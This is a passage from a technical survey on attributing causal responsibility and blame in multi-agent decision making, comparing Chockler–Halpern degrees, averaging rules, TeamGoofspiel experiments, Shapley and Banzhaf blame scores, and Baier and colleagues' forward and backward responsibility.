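Each program's ratio is 1 in its own rows, because the upstream program's later action does not count against it, and 0 in the other program's rows. The weights therefore determine the result.

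| Method | Upstream program | Downstream program |
|---|---|---|
| Largest $m/k$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| AC | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| ACCS | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| ACW | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| ACW-I | 1/2 | 1/2 |

AC has the simplest justification, Baier and colleagues' argument that taking part in many causes is evidence of power over the outcome. ACCS also depends on the number of alternatives. One could argue that an agent with many ways of avoiding a failure has less excuse for it than one that had to find the only action that worked.

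The weakness of ACCS is that the number of alternatives depends on how the modeller describes the options. Suppose the modeller replaces "divert" with "divert left" and "divert right", each with the same effect as the original. The upstream program can do nothing new, but its degree rises from 2/3 to 3/4 under ACCS, while AC is unaffected.

ACW has this problem too, and what it adds is harder to justify. Contingencies often consist of other agents' actions, so an agent's degree can rise because its teammates had several ways of helping, which is a fact about the teammates. One might still call a cause that holds under many contingencies more robust, since avoiding the failure would not have depended on one particular supporting event.

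ACW-I at least accounts for the size of the improvement, which an operator is likely to care about. An alternative that would have saved three minutes was a bigger missed opportunity than one that would have saved one. Triantafyllou and colleagues compare ACW-I to graded causation, which ranks causes higher when their witnesses are more normal, but ACW-I's ranking depends on the improvement. ACW-I adds this information only when outcomes can improve by different amounts. If the outcome is simply whether someone died or a software change was rejected, every pair would have the same improvement and ACW-I would give the same result as ACW.

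### Why the degrees need not add up to 1

Chockler–Halpern degrees need not sum to 1, so they are not shares of responsibility. In the 6–5 vote, each of the six majority voters has a degree of 1, for a total of 6. In the 11–0 vote, the total is 11/6. The total can also be less than 1. When the second reviewer can see the first vote, the information-state definition gives the two reviewers degrees of 1/2 and 0.

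American tort law often doesn't divide responsibility into shares either. Chockler and Halpern imagine that Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle worth 100 dollars. The rocks hit it at the same moment, and either alone would have broken it. Each thrower has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, which suggests that each should pay 50 dollars. But under joint and several liability, the owner can recover all 100 dollars from Suzy if Billy has no money. A standard principle is that one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the injury.

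Triantafyllou and colleagues note that the degrees under their own definition need not add up to 1 either. Under their four methods, the degrees add up to at most 1. This is because $k_c$ is at least the number of actions in the cause in any one pair, so the agents' ratios cannot add up to more than 1, and because each method gives the same total weight to each cause for every agent. The degrees add up to less than 1 when one agent's part in a cause depends on another agent's contingency.

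The four methods thus turn a measure of closeness into something much more like a share. With every cause weighted equally, each winning voter has a degree of 1/6 after the 6–5 vote and 1/11 after the 11–0 vote. The original degrees were 1 and 1/6. The contrast that motivated the original measure has therefore nearly disappeared, and the remaining difference reflects only the number of people on the winning side. However, the averages do distinguish the single voter in a 1–0 election, who has a degree of 1, from the winning voters in a 100–99 election, who have 1/100 each.

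Whether this is an improvement depends on the case. The hundred voters can plausibly claim to share the responsibility. But suppose six negligent safety inspectors let a dangerous bridge open when any one of them could have stopped it. It is much less plausible for each to claim only one-sixth of the responsibility because the other five were negligent too. The largest-$m/k$ rule gives every inspector a degree of 1, which agrees with the legal principle about several wrongdoers.

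Shapley shares of responsibility normally add up to 1. Baier and colleagues apply the Shapley value to a car accident with three victims and four bystanders, who arrive one after another and can each help one victim. Only the first helps, but the fourth would have helped if the third had. The third bystander could therefore have ensured that all three victims got help, while the second and fourth could have done so only by both helping. The Shapley shares are 2/3 for the third bystander and 1/6 each for the second and fourth. Under the Chockler–Halpern rule, the degrees of responsibility would be 1 for the third and 1/2 each for the second and fourth.

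The choice between these scales depends on what the operator wants to do. An operator who only needs to know which program to inspect first can ignore the total. An operator who divides a fixed budget needs shares that add up to 1, and can get them by dividing each degree by the total. After this scaling, the two reviewers' shares no longer show that half of the responsibility was never assigned.

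Scaling also makes failures harder to compare. Baier and colleagues observe that the Chockler–Halpern degree is meant to be comparable across models, whereas their own value only ranks agents within a single model. An operator who retrains any program with a degree above 1/2 needs a number that means the same thing for every failure. Neither the Shapley value nor the averages provide this, because adding more agents who could have prevented the failure lowers everyone's score.

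### How people assign responsibility in groups

Psychologists have tested related ideas by asking people to judge members of a team. In *Finding fault*, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) ran three experiments on how blame depends on the relationships between teammates. An agent's complement is a teammate whose success is useful only together with the agent's own, while a substitute can succeed in the agent's place. People blamed an agent more when its complement had succeeded than when its substitute had.

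Suppose a team needs Carol and at least one of Ann and Bob to succeed. If Carol succeeds but Ann and Bob fail, Ann could have rescued the team, and her Chockler–Halpern degree is 1. If Bob succeeds but Ann and Carol fail, Ann's failure made no difference, and her degree is 0. These degrees differ in the same direction as people's judgements. Zultan and colleagues also found that blame depends on the ways in which an agent can make a difference. This gives some support to methods that use more than the agent's single best case, but it does not show which of the four weightings to use.

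People consider more than how close an agent came to being decisive. *Causal responsibility and counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) explains judgements of responsibility by pivotality, which is whether the agent made a difference to the outcome, and criticality, which is how important the agent seemed for the outcome before anybody acted. The model accounts for the results of earlier studies, and a new experiment that varied both quantities supported it.

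The degrees in this section measure only the first quantity. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2014), in *Attributing responsibility*, argue that this is too narrow, because people's judgments also depend on whether a contribution would have mattered in other possible situations. If so, two programs that came equally close to preventing a failure may seem unequally responsible because the team depended more on one of them from the start. An investigator could estimate this dependence from the model before looking at the run, but it would measure forward-looking responsibility and would need a separate column in the failure report.

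In *Making a positive difference*, Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan (2023) varied the structure of a team's task and the abilities of its members. In some tasks one success was enough, in others everybody had to succeed, and some combined the two. Both structure and ability affected how critical people thought a member was. The best explanation was that people anticipate how much credit a member would get for a success and disregard the possible failures. The formulas use the same calculation whether $\phi$ is a success or a failure. They may therefore match people's judgements less well for an agent that matters mainly for the damage it can do, such as a program that seldom improves a result but can spoil one.

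Gerstenberg's *Counterfactual Simulation in Causal Cognition* reviews later work and describes a model in which people judge causes by mentally simulating what would have happened otherwise. The model predicts people's judgements of responsibility when one agent helps or hinders another. It fits the general approach of comparing the actual run with a counterfactual one, though a definition of actual cause also has to specify what stays fixed.

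Task structure, ability, pivotality and criticality are relevant to how large an agent's degree of responsibility should be. Evidence about these factors does not show whether people accept Counterfactual Eligibility or Actual Cause-Witness Minimality, which determine what actions can be part of a cause. An experiment on Counterfactual Eligibility could use the two reviewers, keeping both approvals the same and varying only whether the second reviewer can see the first vote. This would change the second reviewer's degree of responsibility under the information-state definition but not under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. To test minimality, researchers could ask people how responsible the poisoner and the bystander with the antidote each are for the death.

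## How much the definition changes the result in card games

Cases about assassins and bodyguards show that two definitions of actual cause can disagree, but not how often they do in ordinary play or how much the disagreement changes an agent's degree of responsibility. Triantafyllou and colleagues measured both in simulated games of TeamGoofspiel, the card game used in several earlier examples.

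### The game and the players

Two teams of two players compete for prizes. Each player starts with the cards 1 to $N$, and a shuffled deck of the same cards supplies the prizes. In every round, the top card of the deck is turned over, and each player reveals one card from their hand at the same time. The team with the higher total wins points equal to the prize, and nobody scores if they tie. The players discard their used cards, and the team with more points after $N$ rounds wins.

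The players on one team are the agents, called agent 0 and agent 1. The opponents and the shuffle are part of the environment. The event under investigation is the agents' team not winning, which includes both draws and defeats.

All four players follow simple rules:

- Agent 0 plays the card equal to the prize if it has it. Otherwise it plays its highest card below the prize when its team is ahead, and its lowest card above the prize when it isn't.
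- Agent 1 plays its highest card if the prize is large compared with the average of its hand, and its lowest card otherwise.
- Each opponent picks a card at random. When their team is ahead they choose among cards no higher than the prize, and when it isn't they choose among cards no lower than the prize.

### A draw that the agents could have won

In the published example, $N$ is 5 and the prizes appear in the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. All four players match the prize in every round, so every round is a tie and the game ends 0–0.

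No single card looks like a mistake, but the agents could have won by giving up a large prize. This would have saved a high card for later and put the opponents ahead, who would then have switched to lower cards. If agent 0 had opened with a 1 instead of a 5, the team would have lost the first prize but won the game by one point. If both agents had played a 1 in the second round, they would have lost 4 points but taken all three remaining prizes and won by two.

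The information-state definition returns 19 pairs of a cause and a witness for this draw. These are five of them, with the but-for causes for comparison:

| Changes that would have won the game | Winning margin | But-for cause | Information-state cause | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 0's first card from 5 to 1 | 1 | agent 0's first card | agent 0's first card | none |
| Both agents' second cards from 4 to 1 | 2 | both cards | both cards | none |
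| Agent 1's first card from 5 to 1 and its second from 4 to 3 | 3 | both cards | agent 1's first card | agent 1's second card |
| Agent 1's first card from 5 to 1 and agent 0's third from 3 to 2 | 1 | both cards | both cards | none |
| Agent 1's first card from 5 to 1 and agent 0's fourth from 2 to 1 | 1 | both cards | agent 1's first card | agent 0's fourth card |

In the third row, an action moves from the cause to the contingency because opening with a 1 changes the hand from which agent 1 chooses its second card. Agent 1 would still have its 5, and its policy would play it immediately for the prize of 4. The team wins if an intervention makes agent 1 play the 3 instead and keep the 5 for later.

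The last two rows both combine agent 1's opening with one of agent 0's cards, but agent 0's card stays in the cause in only one of them because the scores differ. By the third round, the opponents have 5 points and the agents have at most 4, so agent 0's team is not ahead, just as in the actual game. By the fourth round, the agents have won the prizes of 4 and 3 and lead 7–5, so agent 0's information has changed.

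The modified Halpern–Pearl definition returns only 13 pairs. It allows agent 1's second card to be held only at its actual value of 4, which rules out the change in the third row. A 4 is still enough to win the game by one point, so agent 1's opening is a cause by itself. This rules out every larger cause that contains the opening.

The information-state definition keeps two of those larger causes, which combine agent 1's opening with either agent 0's second card or its third. It keeps them because its minimality condition applies to the cause and contingency together, and neither cause, taken with its contingency, contains a smaller combination that would have been enough. The opening therefore counts as a complete cause on its own and as half of two other causes, each of which gives agent 0 some responsibility.

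### The degrees of responsibility

The next table gives both agents' degrees under each definition and each rule. All the figures are calculated from the published lists of causes and witnesses. The first number in each cell is agent 0's degree and the second is agent 1's.

| Rule | But-for | Modified Halpern–Pearl | Information-state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler–Halpern (largest $m/k$) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.50 | 1 and 0.50 |
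| AC (every cause equal) | 0.42 and 0.58 | 0.50 and 0.48 | 0.48 and 0.48 |
| ACCS (every cause and alternative equal) | 0.37 and 0.63 | 0.52 and 0.47 | 0.45 and 0.51 |
| ACW (every witness equal) | 0.37 and 0.63 | 0.40 and 0.59 | 0.32 and 0.61 |
| ACW-I (weighted by improvement) | 0.32 and 0.68 | 0.41 and 0.57 | 0.29 and 0.66 |

The AC figures for the information-state definition are averages over nine distinct causes. Agent 0 has a ratio of 1/2 in six of them, 1/3 in one, 1 in one and 0 in one, for an average of 0.48. Agent 1 has the same ratios in a different order, so its average is also 0.48.

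The definition can change which agent ranks as most responsible. Under ACCS, an operator would inspect agent 0 first with the Halpern–Pearl definition and agent 1 first with either of the other definitions. Under AC, the but-for definition puts agent 1 clearly ahead, the information-state definition gives a tie, and the Halpern–Pearl definition puts agent 0 slightly ahead.

The rule matters even more here. With the information-state definition, agent 0's degree of responsibility is twice agent 1's under Chockler–Halpern but less than half of agent 1's under ACW-I. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that responsibility shifts gradually from agent 0 to agent 1 as the rule includes more of the table. The step from AC to ACCS occurs because agent 1 had three alternative openings that could have led to a win, while agent 0 had two.

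The step from ACCS to ACW is harder to accept. Agent 1's opening is the whole cause in eight of the 19 pairs, because each of its alternative openings works only with a second change, and several second changes would do. In seven of the eight, the second change is to one of agent 1's own later cards. Agent 0's opening is the whole cause in only two pairs, because changing it was enough and agent 0's policy would then have chosen suitable later cards. If any of agent 1's alternative openings had been enough on its own, minimality would have excluded the pairs that combine it with a second change. ACW therefore gives agent 1 extra weight because its later policy needed correction in so many ways. Chockler–Halpern instead gives agent 0 the higher degree, since one different card from agent 0 would have won the game.

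### How often the definitions break the two properties

The larger experiment used 250 trajectories in which the agents failed to win, 50 for each game size from 4 to 8 cards. For each trajectory, Triantafyllou and colleagues listed the causes under the but-for and Halpern–Pearl definitions and checked those causes against Counterfactual Eligibility and Actual Cause-Witness Minimality.

The figures are clearest for games with six cards, in which the two agents take 12 actions between them. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, at least half of these trajectories had two or more actions that were counted as part of a cause even though the agent's information had changed. Under the but-for definition, at least half had three or more such actions.

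Violations of minimality were also common. In most six-card trajectories, at least four of the combinations of cause and contingency under the Halpern–Pearl definition contained a smaller combination that would have been enough. Most trajectories had at least 13 combinations in total. The but-for definition cannot violate minimality.

The variant that forbids unnecessary contingencies reduced the number of minimality violations but did not change the number of Counterfactual Eligibility violations. This is expected because the variant changes which actions the test may freeze, not which actions can be in the cause.

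Earlier examples of both problems came from the five-card draw. Agent 1's third card is needlessly frozen in two of its Halpern–Pearl witnesses, one for each alternative opening, and the variant removes only those two.

The number of Halpern–Pearl witnesses depends on whether the search includes contingencies that change nothing. For example, if agent 0 had opened with a 1, its policy would still have played a 4 in the second round. Freezing that card at 4 therefore has no effect, but the definition as written allows it as a contingency. The published list omits such contingencies. Including them would add many more violations of minimality and change the degrees under ACW and ACW-I, which count witnesses separately.

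### How much the violations change the degrees

To measure the effect of the violations, Triantafyllou and colleagues computed the agents' degrees of responsibility, corrected the list of causes and computed the degrees again. They used a different correction for each property:

- For Counterfactual Eligibility, they moved every offending action from the cause to the contingency.
- For Actual Cause-Witness Minimality, they deleted every pair of cause and witness that contained a smaller sufficient combination.

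They then added up the absolute changes in the two agents' degrees. The largest total ranged from 50 to 112 percentage points, depending on the rule, out of a possible 200. A total of 100 points could mean that one agent's degree fell from 1 to 0 while the other's stayed the same, or that both degrees moved by 0.5.

In the five-card draw, for example, correcting the but-for causes for Counterfactual Eligibility gives the causes under the information-state definition, so the total change is the difference between the first and last columns of the table above. It is 0.50 under Chockler–Halpern, 0.17 under AC, 0.20 under ACCS, 0.06 under ACW and 0.05 under ACW-I.

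Chockler–Halpern was also the rule most affected by the correction for Counterfactual Eligibility in the full experiment. The rule uses only the agent's largest value of $m/k$. When one of the agent's own actions moves to the contingency, $m$ falls and $k$ stays the same. In the draw, one but-for cause consists of agent 1's first two cards, which gives agent 1 a ratio of 2/2. When the second card moves to the contingency, the ratio falls to 1/2, and no other cause gives agent 1 a higher one.

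The lower figure is probably not the fairer one. With or without the correction, Agent 1 could have won the game by changing only its own cards. Its degree of responsibility falls because it would have played the next card badly. The same defect halved the degree of the assassin who was ready to poison the water twice. Under Chockler–Halpern, part of the change comes from the rule itself, although Triantafyllou and colleagues present the maximum changes as the potential size of the unfairness that violations cause.

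The other rules avoid this problem because they do not count an agent's own contingencies against it. Under AC, most of the change in the draw comes instead from causes merging. Six but-for causes pair agent 1's opening with a later card. In four of them, the later card becomes a contingency, so those four merge into a single cause, which counts once in the average instead of four times.

Minimality, by contrast, affects the averages more than the Chockler–Halpern degrees. Deleting the pairs that violate it changed the Chockler–Halpern degrees in only one of 250 trajectories, because a pair with an unnecessarily large contingency has a large $k$ and so seldom gives an agent its highest ratio. The averages change more because every witness can count towards them. In the five-card draw, deleting the two oversized witnesses changes the Halpern–Pearl degrees under ACW from 0.40 and 0.59 to 0.47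 and 0.52.

The case of the bodyguard who could not have saved the victim motivated the minimality property. His entire degree of responsibility depends on a combination that the property rejects. If an agent in the card games had been in his position, the correction would have reduced its Chockler–Halpern degree to zero. Given the figure of one in 250, this happened in at most one trajectory. Violations of the property were frequent, but they hardly ever had the consequence that makes the bodyguard's case troubling.

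### How far to trust the figures

Each figure in the 50% to 112% range is the change in the most affected of 50 trajectories for a given rule and game size. These maxima give little information about the median or average change, which an operator needs to judge whether the choice of definition usually matters. The draw suggests that the typical effect could be much smaller, at least under ACW and ACW-I.

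The search also excluded every pair whose cause and contingency together contained more than four actions. Triantafyllou and colleagues set this limit to keep the causes easy to interpret, reasonably arguing that a large set of changes describes a world very different from the actual one. In the five-card draw no listed pair has more than three actions, so the limit may have excluded nothing. In an eight-card game the agents take 16 actions, so the limit is more likely to exclude some pairs. An agent that could have won only by changing five of its own cards would get a degree of 0 from that combination under Chockler–Halpern instead of 1.

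In *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) stress that scores which aggregate over causes need the complete set of causes. Their algorithm provably finds every cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, and they tested it on random models with up to 15 yes-or-no variables. A six-card game already has 12 agent actions with several possible values each, plus the states, observations and information states of every round. Listing every cause in a game this size would therefore go well beyond what they demonstrated.

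The experiment also assumed full knowledge of chance, which matters a great deal in the five-card draw. The opponents were never ahead, so in each round they had to play a card at least as high as the prize, and they had only one such card. Their moves give no information about the cards they would have drawn at random once they were ahead, yet every alternative in the table depends on those cards. Two games with this same record could therefore have different lists of causes and different degrees of responsibility. The simulation stores the chance terms, but a real investigator would have only the record.

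The number of violations also depends on how the players' information states are defined. If players remembered each other's discards, changing one card would alter the information of everyone who acted later, and the but-for definition would violate Counterfactual Eligibility more often even if the cards were played the same way. The game is also small, with two agents and fixed rules of play, so the frequencies may not carry over to other teams.

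The counts are also a problematic basis for choosing between definitions, because both properties come from the same paper as the information-state definition, which satisfies them by construction. Someone who thinks the poisoner is still a cause of the death, even though a bystander could have supplied an antidote, will not see every violation of minimality as an error. The experiment shows that the definitions often give different results, but whether those differences are mistakes depends on the arguments for the properties.

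The rule printed in the published example conflicts with one of the listed witnesses. Under the rule, agent 1 compares the prize with the average of its hand, and subtracts 1 from that average when its team is not ahead. In the witness, agent 1 opens with a 1 and plays a 4 in the fourth round. But under the rule it would play its 5 in the second round, leaving 2, 3 and 4, which average 3. With its team behind, the threshold in the third round would be 2, so for a prize of 3 it would play its highest card, the 4, and would not have it in the fourth round. The witness is possible if the subtraction does not apply while the team is behind, so the printed condition may be the wrong way round. The degrees above are based on the published lists being correct.

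Other researchers could start checking this result with the public code from Triantafyllou and Radanovic's follow-up study, which includes TeamGoofspiel. That study added two more team card games, Euchre and Spades, but it compared ways of searching for causes, using only the information-state definition with the Chockler–Halpern rule. It did not repeat the comparison between definitions, and no independent replication has been found.

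## Dividing a team's shortfall among its agents

A degree of responsibility concerns a single outcome, such as one lost game or one long wait. An operator who has run the same programs for a year may instead complain that the team does worse on average than it could. Addressing that complaint means deciding how much of the lost performance to attribute to each program's policy.

In their 2021 work, Triantafyllou and colleagues measure a team by its expected return $J(\pi)$. This is the average, over all the runs that the joint policy $\pi$ could produce, of the rewards the team collects, with later rewards counting for less. If the agents follow the policies $\pi^b$ and the best joint policy is $\pi^*$, the team's shortfall is

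$$\Delta = J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^b).$$

Dividing it requires knowing what each subset $S$ of the agents could have recovered without help from the rest:

$$\Delta_S = \max_{\pi_S} J(\pi_S, \pi^b_{-S}) - J(\pi^b).$$

The agents in $S$ switch to the policies that work best for the team, while the other agents keep their current policies. The resulting improvement in the team's performance is $\Delta$ when $S$ is the whole team and 0 when $S$ is empty. The improvement is never negative, because the agents in $S$ can always keep their current policies, and it never decreases when another agent joins $S$.

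The agents in $S$ do not have to adopt their part of the best joint policy. Suppose two neighbouring junctions both favour north–south traffic, and the best plan is for both to favour east–west. If only one of them switched, traffic might get worse. In that case, the program controlling that junction could have recovered nothing alone, so its $\Delta_S$ is 0.

### Six properties

A blame score $\beta_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the shortfall, and it cannot be negative. Triantafyllou and colleagues take most of their tests for such scores from the theory of how to share costs:

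- Validity: the scores never exceed the shortfall in total, $\sum_i \beta_i \le \Delta$. This rules out charging agents for losses that never occurred.
- Efficiency: the scores add up to exactly the shortfall, $\sum_i \beta_i = \Delta$. This also rules out leaving part of the loss unassigned.
- Rationality: no group's total exceeds what that group could have recovered, $\sum_{i \in S} \beta_i \le \Delta_S$ for every $S$. This rules out charging a group for an improvement that needed someone else's cooperation.
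- Symmetry: $\beta_i = \beta_j$ if $\Delta_{S \cup \{i\}} = \Delta_{S \cup \{j\}}$ for every $S$ that contains neither agent. This rules out treating interchangeable agents differently.
- Invariance: $\beta_i = 0$ if $\Delta_{S \cup \{i\}} = \Delta_S$ for every $S$. This rules out charging an agent that could not have helped in any company.
- Contribution monotonicity: for two teams, marked 1 and 2, $\beta_i^1 \ge \beta_i^2$ if $\Delta^1_{S \cup \{i\}} - \Delta^1_S \ge \Delta^2_{S \cup \{i\}} - \Delta^2_S$ for every $S$. This rules out lowering an agent's score when it could have added more, or changing the score when its possible additions stay the same.

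Efficiency and rationality each imply validity. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that a method that gives every agent a score of zero passes all of these tests except efficiency. So without efficiency, or a weaker requirement of the same kind, a method can count as fair by these tests without explaining any of the team's shortfall.

### Four methods

Max-efficient rationality distributes as much blame as the rationality property permits. It chooses the scores that solve

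$$\max_{\beta} \sum_i \beta_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i \le \Delta_S \ \text{ for every } S.$$

Marginal contribution simply charges each agent with what it could have recovered alone, $\beta_i = \Delta_{\{i\}}$.

The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index both average what the agent adds to the subsets of the other agents:

$$\beta_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} w_S \left( \Delta_{S \cup \{i\}} - \Delta_S \right).$$

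For the Shapley value, $w_S = |S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!/n!$. This is the average over all the orders in which the $n$ agents could become free to improve their policies, one after another. The Banzhaf index gives every subset the same weight, $w_S = 1/2^{n-1}$. (A fifth method, average participation, deals with a conflict between efficiency and performance monotonicity.)

### Four agents, of whom m must change

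The methods give different results when agents depend on each other. Suppose four identical programs control the lights along a road, and the team recovers its whole shortfall $D$ if at least $m$ of them change their policies, but recovers nothing if fewer do. Then $\Delta_S$ is $D$ for subsets of $m$ or more agents and 0 for smaller ones. The table gives the total blame that each method distributes.

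| | $m=1$ | $m=2$ | $m=3$ | $m=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-efficient rationality | $D$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal contribution | $4D$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | $D$ | $D$ | $D$ | $D$ |
| Banzhaf index | $0.5D$ | $1.5D$ | $1.5D$ | $0.5D$ |

If changing one program is enough to recover $D$, each of the four could have done so alone, so marginal contribution assigns the full $D$ to each of them. If two or more have to change ($m \ge 2$), no program could have recovered anything alone, so marginal contribution assigns zero to all four. Max-efficient rationality also assigns nothing in this case, because the constraint on each single agent holds that agent's score at zero.

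The Shapley value gives each program $D/4$ whatever $m$ is, because exactly one program is the $m$-th to become free in any order, and each program is equally likely to be that one.

The Banzhaf index counts subsets instead. A program makes the difference when exactly $m-1$ of the other three have joined. Of the eight subsets of those three, one has no members, three have one, three have two and one has all three. Each program's score is therefore $1/8$, $3/8$, $3/8$ or $1/8$ of $D$ for $m=1$, $2$, $3$ or $4$ respectively, and adding the four programs' scores gives the totals in the last row. With $m=2$ or $m=3$, the operator would charge the team 1.5 times what it lost.

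Triantafyllou and colleagues ran a similar test in a simulation, in which four agents with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 moved through a small graph. At each step, the agents earned a reward of 1 if the combined weight on the lower path reached a threshold, and lost 1 if not. The thresholds were 1, 7, 9 and 10, and the Banzhaf totals for them are $0.5D$, $1.25D$, $0.75D$ and $0.5D$, so the index assigned too much blame in total at only one of the four. The size of the index's error depends on how evenly the agents share the power to improve the outcome.

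The case of $m=2$ also shows that no method can have both efficiency and rationality. Rationality requires every score to be zero in that case, so the scores can't add up to $D$, as efficiency requires. Game theorists call the set of divisions with both properties the core, and it is empty for this team.

The next table lists which method has which property, according to the proofs and counterexamples of Triantafyllou and colleagues.

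| | Max-efficient rationality | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | yes | no | yes | no |
| Efficiency | no | no | yes | no |
| Rationality | yes | no | no | no |
| Symmetry | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Invariance | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Contribution monotonicity | no | yes | yes | yes |

Max-efficient rationality lacks symmetry because its optimization can have many solutions. With $m=1$, assigning $D$ to one program and nothing to the others is as good a solution as assigning $D/4$ to each. An operator could restore symmetry by always choosing the most even solution, but the method would still assign no blame for a failure of coordination, where an operator most needs help.

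### Why only the Shapley value has all three

The Shapley value is the only method that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and contribution monotonicity. H. Peyton Young proved this for cooperative games in 1985, and Triantafyllou and colleagues prove it for blame scores.

Suppose agent 1 could recover 4 units alone, agent 2 could recover 2 alone, and together they could recover 10. Agent 1 adds 4 if it joins first and $10 - 2 = 8$ if it joins second. In another team, suppose each agent could recover 4 alone and the two together could recover 12. These agents are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them 6. Agent 1 again adds 4 if it joins first and 8 if it joins second, so contribution monotonicity, applied in both directions, requires its score to be 6 in the first team as well.

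Agent 1's score in the original team is therefore 6, the average of 4 and 8, and by efficiency, agent 2's score is 4. Any method with the three properties must give these scores, which are the Shapley values. Larger teams need a longer chain of these comparisons.

The theorem supports the Shapley value only to the extent that one wants the three properties. Symmetry is hard to object to. Efficiency is natural if the operator has a fixed budget to divide, but it makes the Shapley value assign each program $D/4$ even when no program could have improved anything alone. Contribution monotonicity has the least obvious moral appeal, because it lets an agent's score depend on what the other agents could do only through that agent's own additions. The Shapley value does not satisfy a fourth property, performance monotonicity, which requires that an agent's score not rise when the agent improves the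 team's performance.

All of these scores depend on the return alone. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge the objection to this with an example of two drivers at a junction. One ignores a stop sign but could not have prevented the accident, while the other obeys the rules but would have avoided it by speeding. A measure based on consequences assigns more of the blame to the law-abiding driver. Under Invariance, the driver who ignored the sign must receive a score of zero if he could have added nothing in any combination. Triantafyllou and colleagues regard judgements based on duties as a complement to their scores, so an operator who adopts such scores would need a separate record of which rules each agent broke.

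### What the average adds to a single run

Calculating blame scores requires less knowledge than calculating degrees of responsibility. Every $\Delta_S$ compares what different policies would achieve on fresh runs, so the investigator can calculate it from the transition probabilities and the rewards, without knowing how the chance events of a particular run would have turned out under different actions.

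The scores also reflect dispositions that may not be apparent in a single run. Suppose the two software reviewers from the earlier example both have a policy of approving bad changes. One approval is enough to let a change through, so changing one reviewer's policy recovers nothing, while changing both recovers the whole shortfall. Each reviewer therefore gets a Shapley score of $\Delta/2$, whether or not the second can see the first vote. The information-state definition gave the second reviewer a degree of zero when it could see that vote.

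If the second reviewer instead copied the first reviewer's vote, repairing the first would be enough to stop every bad change. The Shapley value would then assign all of $\Delta$ to the first reviewer and none to the second. That seems right for deciding what to repair, though there is little reason to run a reviewer that only copies another's vote.

Averaging can hide a serious fault that appears only in a rare state. For example, a traffic program may fail only when heavy snow falls during a parade. The fault adds almost nothing to $\Delta$ because that state almost never occurs, but when it does, the program may be the sole cause of a crash. The operator needs the trajectory to identify the program as the cause. A program with a large blame score may also have had no part in the crash.

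### Responsibility as the power to prevent an outcome

Baier and colleagues treat the view before a run and the view after it within one framework, an account they published in the same year. They describe the agents' interaction as a tree of moves. Each branching point belongs to a player or to chance, and players may be unable to tell some points apart. When players form a group, they pool what they know. There are then three ways for a group to be responsible for an outcome, and in each case it must be a smallest group that qualifies:

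- Forward responsibility: before the game begins, the group has a joint strategy that is certain to prevent the outcome, whatever the others and chance do.
- Strategic backward responsibility: at some point in the run that took place, the group had such a strategy, given what it knew at that point.
- Causal backward responsibility: the group could have prevented the outcome in that run if the other players had kept their strategies and chance had made the same moves.

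Baier and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide each kind of responsibility among the players. The calculation is the same as for blame scores, except that a group's value is its power to prevent an outcome rather than the return it could recover.

In their accident with three victims and four bystanders, any three bystanders can guarantee that everyone gets help, so each has a forward share of 1/4. Now take a run in which the first and third help and the other two do nothing. Baier and colleagues assign all the strategic responsibility to the fourth, who could see that one more helper would be enough. By their definition, however, the second and third bystanders also qualify as a pair, because when the second one's turn came, the two of them could have guaranteed the rescue. The shares under the definition are these, if each bystander's choice was independent of what the others did:

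| | First (helped) | Second | Third (helped) | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Strategic backward | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Causal backward | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The third bystander helped but still has a strategic share of 1/6, because a guarantee would have needed his cooperation and the definition does not account for his already planning to give it. The causal shares avoid this by keeping his actual strategy, but they treat the second bystander, who could not know what the others would do, the same as the fourth, who could see that the last victim depended on him. Neither row alone would be a good basis for penalties.

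Baier and colleagues also prove that, if players never forget what they knew or did, a group has forward responsibility exactly when it contains a strategically responsible group for every run that ends in the outcome, and no smaller group does. This is because a group that has an opportunity to guarantee avoiding the outcome on every such run can plan in advance to take the first such opportunity it reaches.

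Causal backward responsibility corresponds to the but-for test. If one turns a structural causal model into a game with one player per variable, the causally responsible groups are exactly the but-for causes. When the players are agents, however, a group changes whole strategies, and this removes one of the perverse effects described earlier. The assassin who would have poisoned the water a second time could have saved the victim alone by leaving it clean both times. His share is 1, the same as for an assassin who would have poisoned it only once. Adding the guard who could have locked the dining room leaves the assassin's share at 1, although it lowered the assassin's degree under the averages over causes.

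However, the score no longer shows which of an agent's actions caused the damage. The score also keeps the but-for test's weakness with backups. In the case of the poisoner and the bystander with an antidote, the bystander gets all the causal responsibility and the poisoner gets none.

When Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's arrives, each has a causal share of 1/2, although Billy's degree of responsibility under Chockler and Halpern's measure is 0, as *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) notes. Baier and colleagues defend the equal shares by arguing that Billy's miss, which Halpern's test holds fixed to single out Suzy, is nobody's decision. They compare the case to two assassins who shoot at the same person without knowing of each other, and argue that law and morality would hold both responsible whichever bullet arrived first. This is a reasonable argument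 for holding both to account for trying, but it does not settle who broke the bottle.

### Following the effect of one action

Suppose an investigator knows that a different action at one moment would probably have prevented a failure. That action might have done so by changing the situation directly, or by leading other agents to act differently afterwards. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates these two effects.

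Let $Y_0$ be the outcome of the actual run and $Y_{\text{all}}$ the expected outcome if the action had been different and everything afterwards had responded. The expectation covers all the chance terms consistent with the run. The total counterfactual effect of the action is $Y_{\text{all}} - Y_0$. The method adds a halfway case, $Y_{\text{agents}}$, in which the action stays as it was but every later action is the one its agent would have taken if the action had been different. Then

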